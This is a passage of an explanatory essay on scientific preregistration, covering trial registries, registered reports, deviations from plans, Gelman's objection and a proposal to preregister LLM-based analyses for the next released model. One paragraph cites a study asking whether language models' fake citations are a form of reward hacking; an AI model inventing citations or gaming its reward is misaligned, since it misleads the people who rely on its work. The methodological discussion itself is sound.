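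She doesn't need to hold back data, because she can recruit new volunteers. Holding data back suits researchers who already have a large data set, as Austin and colleagues did when they tested their star-sign associations on the other half of their Ontario data. In a small trial, it reduces statistical power too much. If she had set aside half of her 100 volunteers, her power to detect an effect of 2.5 words in the rest would have fallen from 80 to 55 per cent. The method also stops working if she tests one idea after another on the held-back half.

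Finally, a researcher or founder should promise in writing to stop if the replication fails, and give the promise to whoever controls the budget. An independent committee applied a similar rule in InterMune's second trial. Training in how to test hypotheses made founders more likely to close their projects, though nobody knows whether they closed the right ones.

The founder can do all this in an afternoon. His advertising costs £1,200 per 1,000 visitors and he earns £50 per sale, so he needs 24 sales per 1,000 visitors to break even. Before buying 50,000 visitors, he should send 2,000 new visitors to the twentieth version of the page, unchanged, and decide in advance to drop the campaign if fewer than 48 buy. If the page is no better than the old one, it has about a 12 per cent chance of reaching 48 sales. If its true rate is 29 sales per 1,000, it has about a 92 per cent chance. With a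 page no better than the old one, he would lose about £400 on the test, compared with about £10,000 on the full campaign.

### Do registered studies report fewer successes?

If preregistration prevents false positives, researchers who use it should report fewer successes. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8 per cent). None of the earlier trials were registered in advance, but all the later teams declared a main outcome on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on another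 measure related to heart disease, which the teams might have been able to present as the main result without registration.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. Ordinary heart care had improved by 2000, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the Institute had become more involved in running trials. The timing also weakens the case for registration, because 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, and many of those teams probably registered partway through.

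Deaths from any cause offer a rough check, since researchers have little freedom in how they count them. Trials in which the treatment reduced these deaths also became rarer, falling from 5 of 19 to at most 1 of 25. This suggests that part of the drop in successful trials occurred because the later treatments were less effective. But another 11 of the early trials either did not report deaths or were too small to study them, so the earlier figure may itself be selective.

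Registered reports go further than registration. A journal reviews the introduction and methods before the researchers collect any data, and promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. In 2021 Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared psychology's registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers. The second figure is too high to be believable, because even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 80 per cent power would miss the effect about a fifth of the time.

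This comparison can't isolate the effect of registration either. The promise to publish also means that more failures get published, which would lower the share of successes even if nobody had ever p-hacked. Researchers may also choose registered reports for claims they already doubt.

The evidence for preregistration without a promise to publish is weaker. In *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, Pick, Takola and colleagues cite only one comparison that left out registered reports. It found positive results 69 per cent of the time in preregistered psychology studies and 68 per cent in similar studies without preregistration.

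*The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, May 2026) examined 2,006 sports science papers. Results fully supported the hypothesis in 61 of 134 preregistered papers (46%) and in 608 of 1,072 others (57%).

In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) found a much bigger difference in parapsychology. They looked at a registry in Edinburgh whose administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study, ask for changes to nearly all of them, and don't let anyone withdraw a plan once testing has begun. Studies registered there supported 16 of 100 hypotheses, compared with 95 of 204 in unregistered studies from the same journals. Wiseman and Watt suggest that registries work only when somebody scrutinises the plans, which would explain why ordinary preregistration in psychology seems to do so little. But Watt helped set up the registry, and researchers weren't randomly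 assigned to use it.

Their figure of 16 per cent is also higher than chance would produce. If psychic powers don't exist, only about 5 of the 100 hypotheses should have succeeded. Of the 53 confirmatory studies on the registry, 15 had no posted results, so some failures may be missing. But even if those 15 had each tested as many hypotheses as the others, and all of them had failed, the success rate would still be about 11 per cent. Unless the powers are real, something that registration doesn't prevent, such as flaws in the experiments, must be producing false positives.

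### Vague plans and broken ones

A plan restricts a researcher only if it is specific. "We will test whether the capsule improves memory in adults" would still let her test only the women, drop the slowest students or choose between two measures of recall. A good plan is specific enough for a stranger to run the analysis without asking her any questions.

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from randomised trials in 15 economics journals. If researchers adjust their analyses to reach statistical significance, too many results should fall just on the significant side of the cut-off. Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that registration alone reduced this excess, but the excess around the 5 per cent cut-off was smaller when researchers had also registered a detailed analysis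 plan. Only 44 of the 83 preregistered articles had such a plan. Careful researchers may be more likely to write one, so requiring plans from everyone might achieve less, as Brodeur and colleagues accept.

Researchers also depart from their plans, often without telling anyone. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its departures and nine disclosed none. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* later found that only 28 per cent of papers had either kept to the plan or disclosed every change. In sports science, 93 of the 134 preregistered papers that stated a hypothesis had registered a different one or none.

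Some of these researchers may not know that they have broken their plans. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) was registered as a study of 23 language models but ran only 12 for lack of computing power. Nobody recorded the change. The team noticed it after the main analysis, when someone compared the registered list of models with the one they had used. They then disclosed the change and recalculated the study's statistical power.

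Reviewers rarely compare a paper with its registered plan. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) report in *RegCheck* that only 34.3 per cent of medical journal reviewers in one survey had looked at a trial's registration in the previous two years. They have built a tool that finds matching passages in a plan and a paper and uses a language model to assess whether they agree. It shows both passages so that users can check the model's assessment. The researchers are still evaluating the tool's accuracy.

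Following a preregistered plan exactly doesn't solve the problem of retries. The capsule researcher could have registered each of her 20 variants separately, kept to every plan and published only the seventeenth. Her paper would be preregistered, but its result would be no stronger as evidence than without preregistration. Readers can discover this only if they can see the other 19 plans. Some registries help. AsPredicted blocks submissions nearly identical to earlier ones, and the Open Science Framework makes every plan public after a delay. A plan with a new dose or age group might still pass a duplicate check, so she would also need to list her earlier trials in each plan.

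### Gelman's objection

Zoltan Kekecs invited Gelman to help design the Transparent Psi Project's test of precognition. Gelman refused, and explained why in *Why I'm not participating in the Transparent Psi Project*. He agreed that preregistration would have stopped Bem from getting so many significant results, but he thought it could not fix research on small effects with poor measurements. He wrote that "all the incentives in the world are no substitute for good measurements".

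Kekecs replied that a larger sample would solve the problem of small effects. Gelman answered that someone with a huge sample might detect an effect of 0.003 on some scale, then get −0.002 with different people and 0.001 in another place. Each figure could be accurate, but none would help predict the next result.

Kekecs had a good answer for precognition. The effect could be exactly zero, and little besides questionable research practices could make people seem to beat a random number generator, so the project's null result was informative. Gelman had also warned that one preregistered study in 20 will find something by chance. This probably happened to Walleczek and colleagues, who confirmed a reverse effect that then vanished in a larger study.

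His objection is stronger for the capsule, which might help some people slightly on some days. If it adds half a word, a preregistered trial with 50 people in each group will still usually miss the effect, and will greatly overestimate it when it does detect it. Measuring more precisely would help her more than preregistering. If testing everyone before and after they take the capsules halved the standard deviation of the scores she compares, it would help as much as recruiting four times as many people.

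### Preregistering for a language model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration works only if the researcher has not yet seen the data. If a language model produces the data, she can see them before she registers. Suppose she wants to show that a treatment makes people eat less, and uses a model to judge from their food diaries which of two days had fewer calories. She can try dozens of prompts in private, find one that gives the answer she wants, and then register it. When she runs the registered analysis, she will get much the same answer. She will have followed her plan exactly, but preregistration will not have stopped her from choosing the prompt by its result.

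In June 2026, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah proposed a way round this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. Researchers would develop their prompts on existing models, then register the prompts, the settings, the analysis and a rule for deciding which future models qualify. They would run the final analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards, much as an exact replication repeats an experiment with new volunteers. Researchers can't tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet, and a prompt that produces a false result on one model often fails to do so on the next.

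Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where they knew the truth, using 20 models from four companies and 11 combinations of prompt and settings. In one task, the models classified 100 peer reviews as written by people or AI. The reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, the models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries from people who had received no treatment, so the second day should have had fewer calories about half the time. A combination counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3 per cent of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day as lower in calories at least 53 per cent of the time.

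On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks failed in the review task (74 per cent) and 32 of 44 failed in the diary task (73 per cent). Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice and registered their experiment on 25 March 2026. Grok 4.20 came out six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it. When they simulated a cheat who registered the most promising combination each time, at least 60 per cent of the hacks still failed. Real effects survived a change of model about as well as they survived a repeat on the same model. The median wait for the next release is only about ten days.

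The diary result is less impressive than it looks, because 53 per cent is easy to reach by chance. Someone tossing a coin for each pair would reach it about 31 per cent of the time. In the published results, 24 per cent of the usable combinations of model, prompt and settings reached it (44 of 184), and a combination that had worked on one model worked on the next 27 per cent of the time. So knowing what had misled the old model gave a cheat almost no advantage with the new one, and the proposal depends on this. But many of these hacks were probably small random shifts that would have disappeared anyway. Only two of the 184 results reached 59 per cent, roughly the level needed to pass a significance test on 100 pairs.

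A researcher could still register many combinations separately and report the one that happened to work, as with the 20 capsule variants. Thomas and colleagues rely on the registries to prevent this. They tested the method only on tasks with two possible answers, so nobody yet knows how well it works on other tasks. Waiting for the next model won't remove a bias it shares with older models, so researchers would still need some human labels.
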